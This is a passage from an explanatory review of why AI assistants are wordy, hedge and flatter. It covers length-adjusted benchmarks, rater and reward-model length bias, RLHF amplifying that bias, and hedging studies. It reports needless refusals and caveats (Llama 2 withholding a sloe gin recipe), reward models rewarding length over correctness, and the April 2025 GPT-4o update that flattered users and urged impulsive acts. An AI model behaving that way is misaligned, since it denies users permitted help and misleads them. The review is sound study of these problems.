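| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.8 | 2,920 | 44.1 |

On the main test, Sol beat GPT-5.5 Instant by 1.2 points before scores were adjusted for length and by 3.6 after, so two thirds of the reported improvement is credit for shorter answers. OpenAI also reports that Luna improved on GPT-5.5 Instant in every test, but on the main one Luna scored slightly lower before the adjustment (50.7 against 50.9). On HealthBench Professional, Sol's answers were a little longer than its predecessor's and it led by about 16 points with or without the adjustment, so length doesn't explain that lead.

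Sol deserves those extra points if it met as many criteria in fewer words, because that is better for a patient. The raw scores at least show that Sol's shorter answers did not do worse on these tests.

OpenAI's slope comes from its own models, and applying it to other developers' models can change a ranking. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses OpenAI's formula to compare KMed-31B, a medical model, with GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Hard. KMed-31B's adjusted score was 25.3 and Sol's was 41.2. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, so the adjustment lowered its score by roughly 16 points, while Sol gained about two for averaging 1,700. This implies raw scores of about 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for Sol, so KMed-31B met more of the criteria but scored far lower after the adjustment. That may be the right result, since 4,100 characters is a lot to read, but it depends on a character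 of KMed-31B's text being worth as much as a character of the OpenAI models' text.

The adjustment is also linear, with no minimum length, so an empty reply with a raw score of zero would get about 12 points on the main test and nearly 16 on HealthBench Hard. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a similar correction but gives zero to any answer with a safety-critical error, however short. Good short answers can still score above the nominal maximum.

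The scores of real answers don't seem to change linearly with length. *MDIA* (2026) reports how a diagnostic system's scores on HealthBench Professional varied with the length of its answers. Answers under 2,000 characters did worst, averaging 0.47 out of 1, because they left out details that the grader was looking for. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. Questions differ in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that lengthening the short answers would have helped, but OpenAI's formula rewards those short answers.

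The developers of MDIA then told the system to cut filler, preambles and needless headings but never drug doses, warning signs or possible diagnoses. The average answer fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789. Under OpenAI's length penalty, that cut adds 4.7 points if the answers lose nothing the grader's criteria reward. A length penalty is meant to encourage this kind of cutting, which worked here because people who knew the subject had written down what the system must keep. A developer who merely trained a model to write less would gain the same 4.7 points for a cut of the same size, and would lose points only if the grader's criteria covered the missing material.

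### Length and content

Shortening an answer means removing particular words, and the effect depends on which ones. All the corrections overlook this and treat length as something that can be removed without changing the rest of the answer. In GPT-5.5 Instant's answer about cycling to Ocean Beach, the passage on mist was longer than the warning about rip currents, but only the warning could matter much to the rider. A regression or a per-character penalty takes account only of length, so it would lower the score more for the passage on mist because it was longer, not because it mattered less.

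YapBench comes closest to assessing content, because it compares each answer with a minimal one. This works only where the minimal answer is obvious, which excludes most of the conversations people complain about. For anything harder, someone would have to decide sentence by sentence what the answer needed, and the Poddar team had trouble agreeing on that.

None of the methods records whether the person who asked the question wanted the extra text. YapBench relies on its researchers' judgment, AlpacaEval on another model's, and HealthBench on a grader that follows a list. Arena comes closer because its voters write their own prompts, but each vote covers the whole answer. Someone who votes for the longer of two answers may have valued the extra detail or put up with it because the answer was right.

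This limits how useful the numbers are in the dispute over preference labels. Arena's coefficient of 0.249 is good evidence that longer answers win more votes than the models' identities would predict. If they win because the extra text is useful, the labels are accurate and a length correction makes them worse. If length gives an impression of thoroughness that fades once people use the answer, the correction brings the scores closer to what users want. The coefficient would be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires an experiment that changes an answer's length while keeping its content fixed, or one that follows people after they have chosen.

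## Why do side-by-side judgements reward longer answers?

Longer answers win more comparisons than shorter ones, though not by a wide margin. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the longer answer won in three public collections of preference labels. It won 55.7 percent of the time when human raters compared answers to open-ended questions, and 59.6 percent when the labels came from votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In the third collection, which was synthetic, a model wrote both answers, with a prompt that made one of them deliberately worse. The longer answer was the better one 63.1 percent of the time.

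These rates don't show why longer answers win. A longer answer might contain more useful material, or raters might take length as a sign of knowledge or effort. Raters might also prefer longer answers because they never have to use the answer they choose, or because seeing both answers makes them notice what the shorter one left out.

### Why a person might choose the longer answer

A longer answer may deserve to win if it contains more. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five AI models 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other broke off early. The models chose the complete answer 88 to 100 percent of the time. A judge who always picked the longer answer would have got every pair right. Real collections of labels presumably contain many milder cases like these, so some of the 55.7 percent is good judgement and not length bias.

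Length can also make an answer more convincing without making it more useful. In one experiment from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people each read 40 answers a model had given to exam and trivia questions and judged how likely each answer was to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a phrase about how sure the model was.

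People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. The results were 25 times as likely if going from short to long explanations affected confidence as if it didn't (a Bayes factor of 25). But the longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong answer picked at random, people were more confident in the right one 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with none, where guessing would give 50 percent. The difference between 54 and 57 percent is too small to mean much.

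This is good evidence that people who can't check an answer trust it more when it is longer. It is less direct evidence about preference labels, because participants saw one answer at a time and judged whether it was correct, not whether they preferred it. Steyvers and colleagues also didn't ask whether longer answers seemed to have taken more effort.

The idea that raters favour length because they don't have to act on the answer is plausible but mostly untested. A rater has to read both answers whichever one wins, so choosing the longer one costs nothing extra. A user who wants to know whether to take a jacket has to find the advice among everything else. But the Stack Exchange votes count somewhat against this explanation. Some of those voters presumably had the problem the answer was about, and they still favoured the longer answer slightly more often than the raters did. (Votes are an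 imperfect comparison, since people don't always read the two answers together and an older answer has had longer to collect them.)

Seeing two answers together probably also makes omissions more visible. Someone who read only GPT-5.6 Sol's advice about cycling to Ocean Beach would probably not notice that it lacked a warning about rip currents, but would notice after reading GPT-5.5 Instant's answer, which included one. However, the comparison can also expose padding, because a rater can see when the longer answer adds nothing to the shorter one.

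### Lengthening an answer without changing its content

When people compare two versions of the same answer, they mostly choose the shorter one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this along with four other features that reward models might favour for bad reasons. For length, the researchers took 100 one-sentence questions that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to be longer with nothing else changed, then rewrote the long version to be shorter. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so that any side effects of rewriting would roughly cancel out.

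The researchers built pairs for the other features in the same way. Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. The vagueness questions were about research on language technology, and for those pairs the three judges were the researchers themselves. Four openly available reward models scored the same pairs.

| Feature | Altered version of the answer | How often reward models chose it | How often people chose it |
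|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The same points in more words | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure | Lists in place of prose | 89.5% | About as often |
| Jargon | Technical terms in place of plain ones | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | Many broad claims in place of a few specific ones | About 61% | Much less often |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with the user's opinion | A little less often than people | About 50% |

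People and reward models leaned in opposite directions on length. People rejected jargon about four times in five, while reward models showed almost no preference either way. The two agreed on lists, which both seem to favor.

Most people in this study chose the shorter answer, even though they weren't going to use the answers and saw both versions together. So neither condition is enough to make people favour padding. If longer answers win real comparisons, it is probably because they usually differ from shorter ones in more than padding, or because raters can't tell how much of the difference is padding when the two answers were written separately. Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked participants to justify each choice in writing, which would tend to make them read more closely than a hurried rater would.

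The pairs differ in more than length, which the method is meant to isolate. In the published example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a much stiffer one that mentions jogging, half an hour a day and cortisol, adding some information and a fair amount of jargon. People who rejected the longer version may have been rejecting the jargon. When jargon was tested alone, they disliked it even more than length.

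The judges also often disagreed with each other about length. After dropping ties and three-way splits, the researchers had 89 pairs, and their reported agreement rate implies that the judges were unanimous on only 14. Overall, the judges still clearly leaned against the longer version, which won about 30 of the 89 pairs, an unlikely result if people had no preference. But the verdict on any single pair is unreliable. This affects the paper's miscalibration rate, which measures how often a reward model's choice differs from the majority's. Even a very good reward model would score badly on this if the majority was often two against one.

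Bharadwaj and colleagues point to the training data as a source of the reward models' biases, but it explains the bias towards longer answers less well than the biases towards lists and jargon. In a sample of 2,500 labelled pairs from the collection used to train all four models, an answer with a list beat one without 65.5 percent of the time, and an answer with jargon beat one without 54.4 percent of the time. The correlation between length and the winning answer was about the same in the training data as in the matched pairs, where people leaned towards the shorter version. The data therefore doesn't seem to have had a surplus of long winners for the reward models to learn from, and the source of the length bias is unclear.

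The researchers then tried to remove the models' preference for length. They lengthened the losing answers in existing labels, kept them labelled as losers, and trained the reward models further on 1,000 of these new pairs. The models then chose the longer version about 15 percentage points less often, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. But their disagreement with the human majority on length fell by only 3.4 points, and with so few pairs the true change could have been anything from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 11. The extra training clearly reduced the preference for length, but it is much less certain that it made the models any better at identifying the answers people thought were too long.

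### How much of RLHF's gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues studied the effects of training an assistant against a reward model that tends to score longer answers higher. They used small Llama models from 2023, so their figures are not estimates for current assistants. But developers of current assistants rarely publish enough to allow the same analysis.

The researchers trained a model with RLHF on each of their three collections of labels. The answers got longer every time, and the reward model's scores went up. To see how much of the improvement came from length, they grouped answers into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. Scores would rise within the bands if RLHF had made answers better at a given length. If it had only made answers longer, scores within the bands would stay the same and answers would move into the longer, higher-scoring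 bands.

| Source of labels | Average length before and after RLHF (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate after normal RLHF | Win rate with a reward for length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters (WebGPT) | 100 to 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Forum votes (Stack Exchange) | 203 to 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| Synthetic pairs (RLCD) | 59 to 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

With labels from human raters, the average reward rose by 0.82, and only 0.02 of that was improvement at a given length. The 0.02 figure is rather uncertain because RLHF had more than doubled the length of the answers, so few answers from before and after training were similar enough in length to compare. When the researchers trained a version that had to stay closer to the starting model, more answers were comparable in length, and the share of the gain not due to length was still only 15.1 percent.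 The Stack Exchange figure is much higher partly because those answers were already near the maximum length and had little room to grow.

The last two columns of the table come from a different experiment. The researchers replaced the reward model with a reward that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length, somewhat longer than the assistant's usual answers. AI judges then compared the resulting answers with those from the starting model. The length-only reward did about as well as normal RLHF on all three collections.

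The researchers warn that their judges may be biased towards longer answers, but this can't be the whole explanation. They also had the starting model write eight answers to each question and kept the longest. On the human-rater questions, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48 percent of comparisons, while those from the model trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent. The researchers suggest that a model which must write more, while staying close to its original way of writing, can't just repeat itself and has to find more to describe. If they are right, rewarding length also adds some useful content, and a developer who watched only win rates would have little reason to suspect a problem.

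The reward model trained on human raters' labels wasn't very good at predicting those labels. It picked the winner 61.5 percent of the time, when always picking the longer answer would have been right 55.7 percent of the time. Yet its scores for different answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found a likely reason by tracking how confident the reward model was about each label during training. It stayed close to undecided on most labels. When it was confident, it usually favored the longer answer, including when that was wrong. Because a label records only the winner, most of what decides a rater's choice is hard to learn from it, but length is easy to learn.

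Removing the imbalance from the labels had mixed results. The researchers discarded pairs until long and short answers won equally often at each difference in length. With the human raters' labels, the correlation with length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6 percent, close to chance. The change worked well with the Stack Exchange labels. The assistant's answers shortened to 148 tokens, less than before RLHF, and beat those from normal RLHF 57 percent of the time. With the synthetic labels, the reward model's scores still correlated with length almost as strongly as before.

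### From 55 percent to 98 percent

A slight preference in the labels can become a nearly universal habit in the assistant even if every stage of training works as intended. Suppose there are two equally good answers to a question, and raters choose the longer one 55 percent of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model will fit these labels best if it scores the longer answer higher by

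ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20

RLHF then adjusts how often the assistant gives each answer. Let p₀ be the share of the time it gave the longer answer before this training and p the share afterwards. Write Δ for the reward gap and β for the weight of the penalty on departing from the starting model. Leaving out a constant, training maximises

pΔ − β[p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

The first part is the extra reward from giving the longer answer more often. The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far the new shares have moved from the old ones. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

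p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp(Δ/β)

So training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(Δ/β). If Δ is 0.20 and β is 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of exp(0.20/0.05), or about 55. An assistant that started with even odds would then give the longer answer about 98 percent of the time.

| Penalty weight (β) | Odds of the longer answer multiplied by | Share of longer answers, starting from 50% |
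|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.12 | 5.3 | 84% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |

With a weight of 1, the assistant would give the longer answer exactly as often as raters choose it. Any smaller weight exaggerates their preference. Singhal and colleagues used 0.04 in their standard runs, which is a little more extreme than the example. When they raised it to 0.12 with the human raters' labels, the average answer fell from 230 tokens to 120. The formula predicts such a drop, but the same change barely affected length with the other two collections.

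The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, which differ only in length, that the reward model has learned the 55 percent exactly, and that training continues until it reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty. Real assistants choose among a huge number of answers of every length, developers often stop training early or add other rewards, and a real reward model may have learned a gap much larger or smaller than the labels justify. The 98 percent therefore illustrates how the mechanism works and is not a prediction for any product.

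The calculation shows how an assistant could be wordy even if raters and users wanted the same thing. If users were split 55 to 45 in favor of longer answers, as the raters are, the labels would accurately record what users want. The assistant would still give nearly everyone the longer answer, and 45 percent of users would have reason to complain.

The formula also implies that if raters chose the shorter answer 55 percent of the time, the same training would produce an assistant that gave the shorter answer 98 percent of the time.

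### Reward models and AI judges that favour shorter answers

Some newer reward models favour short answers in at least some situations. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a right answer of about 171, and a wordy version of the right answer that averaged 477. A good reward model should score both right answers above the wrong one.

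| Reward model | Chose the right answer when it was concise | Chose the right answer when it was wordy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older DeBERTa model strongly prefers longer answers. It couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when the two were about equally long, so its 83.7 percent accuracy when the right answer was wordy must come almost entirely from picking the longer one. The other four models are biased against longer answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. AllenAI's model scored a wrong answer above a wordy right one in nearly 44 percent of cases, compared with 19 percent when the right answer was concise.

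A small Llama model wrote the wordy versions, under instructions to explain every step and at least double the length. It may have introduced some mistakes, in which case part of the penalty was deserved. Still, a student who needs the answer to a maths problem is better off with a correct 477-word response than a wrong 184-word one.

On RewardBench 2, a broad test that includes chat and safety as well as reasoning, two of these models still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with correlations of 0.37 for AllenAI's model and 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B. These figures combine answers to many different questions, so they may partly reflect that some questions need longer answers. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same everyday request, the correlation between length and score was much weaker, averaging 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. A reward model can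 apparently score longer answers higher in general but lower on a particular kind of question, which a single correction for length would not fix.

Fein and colleagues tried a more targeted repair. They compared a reward model's internal activity on wordy and concise right answers, found the direction in which the two differed on average, and removed the activity along that direction before the model calculated its score. This raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on wordy right answers from 56.2 to 75.5 percent without hurting its accuracy on concise ones. But the same repair lowered the DeBERTa model's accuracy from 83.7 to 46.6 percent, about what guessing would give.

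AI models that act as judges also disagree about length, which matters for training because developers sometimes use them in place of human raters. Soumik gave five of them 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long, and the right verdict was a tie. The score below is the share of pairs in which a judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so zero means no net preference for length.

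| Judge | Lean towards the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro favour padded answers by a margin large enough to take seriously. Claude chose the shorter answer in six more of the 50 pairs than it chose the longer one, which could easily be chance. One of the paper's main claims is that all five judges prefer concise answers, but its own figures show the opposite for three of them. None of these judges is a current model, so the ranking may be different now.

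All five judges chose the complete answer nearly every time when the shorter one broke off early. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro appear to reward length whether or not it adds anything, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 appear to reward it mainly when it does. Formatting affected most of the judges more than length did. Given the same content with and without markdown (headings, bullets and bold text), four of the five favoured the formatted version by 0.40 or more, while two people judging a sample of the pairs chose it only 57 percent of the time on average.

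The bias towards length also appears in models that judge speech. *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) found a significant verbosity bias in models that listened to two spoken answers and picked the better one. Training a voice assistant with such a judge could make its answers longer, and users can't skim spoken answers.

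## Why do assistants hedge and repeat caveats?

Hedging makes answers longer, but the earliest explanation from a developer attributes it partly to the instructions given to raters, rather than to the preference for longer answers. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes told users that a simple question had no single answer, as it did with the cannonball and the pumpkin. They suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit what one doesn't know. They thought raters may have ended up rewarding answers that merely hedged, and the reward model would then have learned to do the same.

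They didn't test this or count how often the model hedged too much. Readers also can't check the wording that may have caused the problem, because the published instructions come from the final evaluations. Raters in those evaluations had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks, whereas helpfulness came first during the labelling that trained the model.

The published instructions do penalise hedging when a question rests on a false premise. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, raters should mark down the reply "It's not totally clear" and prefer an answer that corrects the premise. InstructGPT made this kind of mistake when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It replied that there was no clear answer, listed several theories, noted the lack of hard scientific evidence, and left the matter to the individual, without ever saying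 that the premise was wrong.

### Raters tend to mark hedged answers down

Other studies suggest that raters left to their own judgement dislike hedging. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions, including one to be cautious and uncertain and another to be authoritative and persuasive. One group of people scored the quality of the answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and a separate group scored how assertive the answers were. The two scores correlated at 0.68, and the cautious answers got the lowest quality ratings.

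Some of that may be a reaction to refusals. The instruction to be cautious raised the share of answers that refused the task from 3.5 to 24 percent, and in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, refusal lowered ratings more than any other fault. The correlation also doesn't show which is the cause, since an answer may seem more assertive because it is good.

The results on factual errors are more worrying. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 of the answers themselves and found that the paid raters had missed many errors, especially when the answer was assertive. Raters reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their own marking isn't unbiased, but it was more careful than the raters'.

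The labels that developers train on show a weaker version of the same preference. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four public collections of preference labels for phrases that express doubt, and found them in 4.47 percent of the winning texts and 5.02 percent of the losing ones. When a hedged text competed with a plain one, the hedged text won about 9 percent less often. Raters also slightly preferred plain statements to ones with emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain".

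Zhou and colleagues call raters' dislike of hedging a bias against uncertainty, but it could partly be good judgement. In their tests of nine models on multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed doubt were right 32 percent of the time, and answers that expressed certainty were right 53 percent. A rater who knew the subject and cared only about correctness would therefore also reject hedged answers more often. However, raters choose longer texts more often than shorter ones, and longer texts have more room for hedges. That should have put more hedges in the chosen texts, so the dislike of hedging may be somewhat stronger than these percentages suggest.

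Zhou and colleagues examined a reward model trained on those four collections, and its scores favored plain wording over hedged wording much more strongly than the labels did. When they gave it questions about capital cities with replies in different wordings, plain replies scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies predicts that a rater would choose the plain one more than 99 times in 100. If the 9 percent difference in the labels means that plain texts won about 54.5 comparisons in 100, the gap that best fits the labels is only ln(54.5/45.5), or 0.18. The comparison is rough, because "I think it's" is most of a reply about a capital city but a tiny part of a long answer. Still, RLHF with this reward model would train an assistant to express doubt less often.

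Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that in two families of models, those trained only to continue text expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the versions trained with RLHF did the opposite. One of the families was GPT-3, from which OpenAI also made InstructGPT. The finding counts against the idea that RLHF generally makes models hedge more, but it doesn't refute Ouyang and colleagues, who complained about hedging on simple questions. Models can also avoid committing to an answer without using phrases such as "I'm not sure."

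There is a simple reason why labels might discourage even useful hedges. Suppose two answers make the same claim, one plainly and one with a hedge. A rater who thinks the claim is right chooses the plain answer, and a rater who notices that it is wrong chooses the hedged one. If the claim is right with probability p, and raters notice a fraction s of errors, the hedged answer wins

(1 − p) × s

of the time. With p at 0.6 and s at 0.5, it wins only 20 percent of comparisons, although the claim is wrong 40 percent of the time. If raters miss half of all errors, the hedged answer can't win most comparisons however unreliable the model is. Real raters have other reasons for their choices, but this one requires no dislike of hedging at all. They only have to miss errors, as the raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues did.

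### Instructions and safety rules push the other way

If raters mark hedges down, something other than their ratings must explain the hedges that users complain about. The explanation is partly that expressing doubt and adding a warning are different behaviors, and a model can do one without the other.

Hosking and colleagues give an example from Llama 2, an open model that Meta trained with RLHF. When asked how to make sloe gin, a liqueur of gin, sugar and blackthorn fruit, with no special instruction, the model gave no recipe. It warned that making the drink at home might be illegal in some places and that some recipes might contain toxic ingredients. When told to be authoritative, it was much more enthusiastic, but it advised consulting a medical professional before drinking any alcohol and only then began to list the ingredients. Command, whose developer had not trained it with this form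 of RLHF, answered the original question with a recipe.

Llama 2 was also more assertive than the other models for a given quality rating, which Hosking and colleagues take as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness. Yet the same model advised a person with a recipe question to see a doctor. A general preference for assertive answers doesn't explain that warning. Safety training is the more likely cause, though the example can't establish this, since the models differed in many other ways.

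Developers deliberately train assistants to give some warnings and referrals. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant in October 2025, with guidance from mental health experts, to recognise signs of distress better and point people to crisis services. Such a referral is valuable to a person in danger, but a model that wrongly detects distress will also give it to someone who was only complaining about work, and that person will see it as a needless caveat. Missing a real crisis is much worse than annoying someone, so a developer has good reason to accept a fair number of false alarms.

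System prompts can add hedging without further training. A single sentence telling the model to act cautious, defensive and unfamiliar with the topic raised refusals from 3.5 to 24 percent. Businesses that build on these models wouldn't use that sentence in a product, but they often have legal reasons to ask for caution, and a model may apply such a request to questions that don't need it.

Labelling instructions, safety training and system prompts could therefore each produce caveats that raters wouldn't choose on their own. None of these studies measures how much each contributes in a current assistant. To find out, a developer would have to build otherwise identical assistants with and without each one, then count the caveats in their answers.

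### When a hedge helps the user

A calibrated hedge helps the user judge how far to trust a claim. "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" is calibrated if the assistant says "I'm not sure" mainly about answers it often gets wrong. A routine caveat would be the same whether the answer was likely to be right or wrong. For example, Llama 2's advice to see a medical professional before drinking alcohol could go with any drinks recipe, correct or not.

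A calibrated hedge helps readers judge how likely an answer is to be right, but a routine caveat doesn't, because it appears with right and wrong answers alike. Some warnings are useful for other reasons. The note about rip currents in the cycling answer described a danger at that beach on that day, though it gave the rider no information about how reliable the forecast was.

Zhou and colleagues tested how people use hedges with a game about obscure capital cities. They first showed 25 people only the opening words of an assistant's answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on confident openings about 90 percent of the time, plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90 percent, and hedged ones about 10 percent. So when an assistant leaves out a hedge, people treat its answer much as if it had claimed to be certain.

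In the next stage, three new groups of 25 each played 50 rounds with feedback. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. Half the answers were wrong. If an answer is right with probability p, relying on it earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

points, so it pays to rely on an answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. By this scoring, the hedged answers in the test of nine models, which were right 32 percent of the time, would lose a user 0.36 points each. The confident ones, at 53 percent, would earn 0.06. A hedge is worth reading if it separates answers like these, and a caveat attached to all of them would be worth nothing.

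The groups differed in how the assistant behaved in the first 20 rounds:

| Assistant's wording in the first 20 rounds | Good decisions, first 20 rounds | Good decisions, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Confident when right, hedged when wrong | 97% over all 50 rounds | |
| Confident in five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Hedged in five right answers | 66% | 98% |

People who saw calibrated hedges learned to use them almost perfectly. Needless hedges did more damage than false confidence at first, but people recovered once the hedges became accurate. People who saw false confidence never fully recovered, even though the assistant's wording was accurate for the last 30 rounds. They also became slightly more willing to rely on hedged answers, all of which were wrong.

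This was a small study of people in the United States, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to guard against careless answers. Real users can rarely check an answer immediately, so they would learn more slowly. But the result is directly relevant to preference labels, because people benefit from accurate hedges over a series of answers, as they learn what the assistant's wording means. A rater who compares two answers to one question has no chance to learn this. A stronger test would have the same people choose between hedged and plain answers and then play the game, which Zhou and colleagues didn't do.

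### Writing more when less certain

Uncertainty may also cause both hedging and length, regardless of what raters like. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) describe "verbosity compensation", where a model uses more words than it needs even though the user asked it to be concise. They compare this to people hesitating when they are unsure.

They gave 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three words long, told them to be as concise as possible, and counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbose. Some of the extra words amounted to hedging. When asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 items, one model replied that it was very large. Another was asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear. The answer was bunny costumes, but the model listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit, presumably to cover several possibilities. Others repeated the question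 or added unrequested details.

To measure accuracy, Zhang and colleagues counted how many of the words in the correct answer appeared in the model's answer. This favours long answers, which have more chances to include the right word. The verbose answers still did worse:

| Model | Answers that were verbose | Accuracy of concise answers minus accuracy of verbose ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 15.5 points |
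| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.5% | 9.3 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.2% | 8.5 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 13.6% | 13.5 points |

These figures are averages over five sets of questions. The 50.4 percent given for GPT-4 in the paper's summary is GPT-4o's result on one set, about books and film scripts. Verbose answers weren't always less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 9.4 points higher on that same set when it was verbose. All of these models are now old.

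The researchers also estimated how uncertain four of the models were, and longer answers were associated with greater uncertainty in all of them. For three open models, they measured perplexity, which is higher when a model gives its own words lower probabilities. For the fourth, they generated several answers to each question and measured how much those answers differed.

Based on a close look at examples, Zhang and colleagues suggest why models might give longer answers when they are uncertain. When a model is confident, one informative first word has a much higher probability than the rest. When it isn't, the probabilities are spread out, and the model may start with a safe word that carries little information, such as one from the question. It then has to continue the sentence, which makes the answer longer. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation, and difficult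 questions could cause both uncertainty and long answers. Zhang and colleagues also didn't compare models before and after preference training, so it's unclear whether the habit comes from preference labels or was there already.

If the pattern holds in ordinary conversations, extra length is a weak sign that an answer may be wrong, yet users seem to trust longer answers more. Steyvers and colleagues found this effect with longer explanations, though they tested full explanations and not a few surplus words. Training the model to be brief would remove this clue without making the model any more certain. The user would then get a short, plain answer, which people in the capital-city game treated as confident.

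Length benchmarks don't help much in telling useful hedges from unnecessary ones. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* includes questions that people often get wrong, such as the capital of Australia, partly to catch assistants that add disclaimers to a simple fact. Counting those disclaimers as surplus is fair when a question has one well-known answer, but on harder questions it would penalise hedges that users need.

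### What developers' written rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec indirectly discourages needless hedges. Its rule of thumb for expressing uncertainty usually doesn't cover routine caveats, because they have no bearing on what the user should do. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists the rules in the second version, from February 2025. It classes "Express uncertainty" as a guideline and the rule to provide information without giving regulated advice as developer-level.

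A rule's level determines who can change it. Guidelines rank lowest, below instructions from users, while developer-level rules rank above users. So a user can ask ChatGPT to stop expressing uncertainty, but can't release it from the rule about regulated advice in areas such as medicine and law. That rule gives the model a reason to keep recommending a professional after the user has asked it to stop, which is one way caveats get repeated, although the rule doesn't require a disclaimer in every answer.

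OpenAI's 18 August 2026 revision of the Model Spec clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, like the one InstructGPT mishandled in its answer about socks. The revision also added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The section could help users decide when to trust an answer, or it could produce more routine caveats if a model states its limits even when they're irrelevant to the question.

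Anthropic's constitution sets out how Claude should behave. The version published in January 2026 lists needless caveats among the familiar failures of an overcautious assistant, along with lecturing people who didn't ask for it and refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms. It also says Claude should be calibrated about its own uncertainty.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Instant gave fewer unnecessary caveats, and said the update reflected user feedback. Routine caveats are easier to remove than expressions of uncertainty. Even without knowing whether a sloe gin recipe is good, a judge can see that it doesn't need advice to consult a medical professional. But to decide whether "I'm not sure" belongs in an answer, the judge has to know how often the model is wrong when it says that.

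## Do quick ratings differ from what users want over weeks of use?

A quick rating is a judgement someone makes while using a live product, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. It takes a few seconds, but the person may use the assistant for months. If quick ratings mislead developers, there should be traits that people rate highly at first and dislike later, and flattery is the best-documented candidate.

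### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April and published two explanations within the week.

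The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thinks users' ratings probably made the flattery worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and the post includes no test of the thumbs signal on its own.

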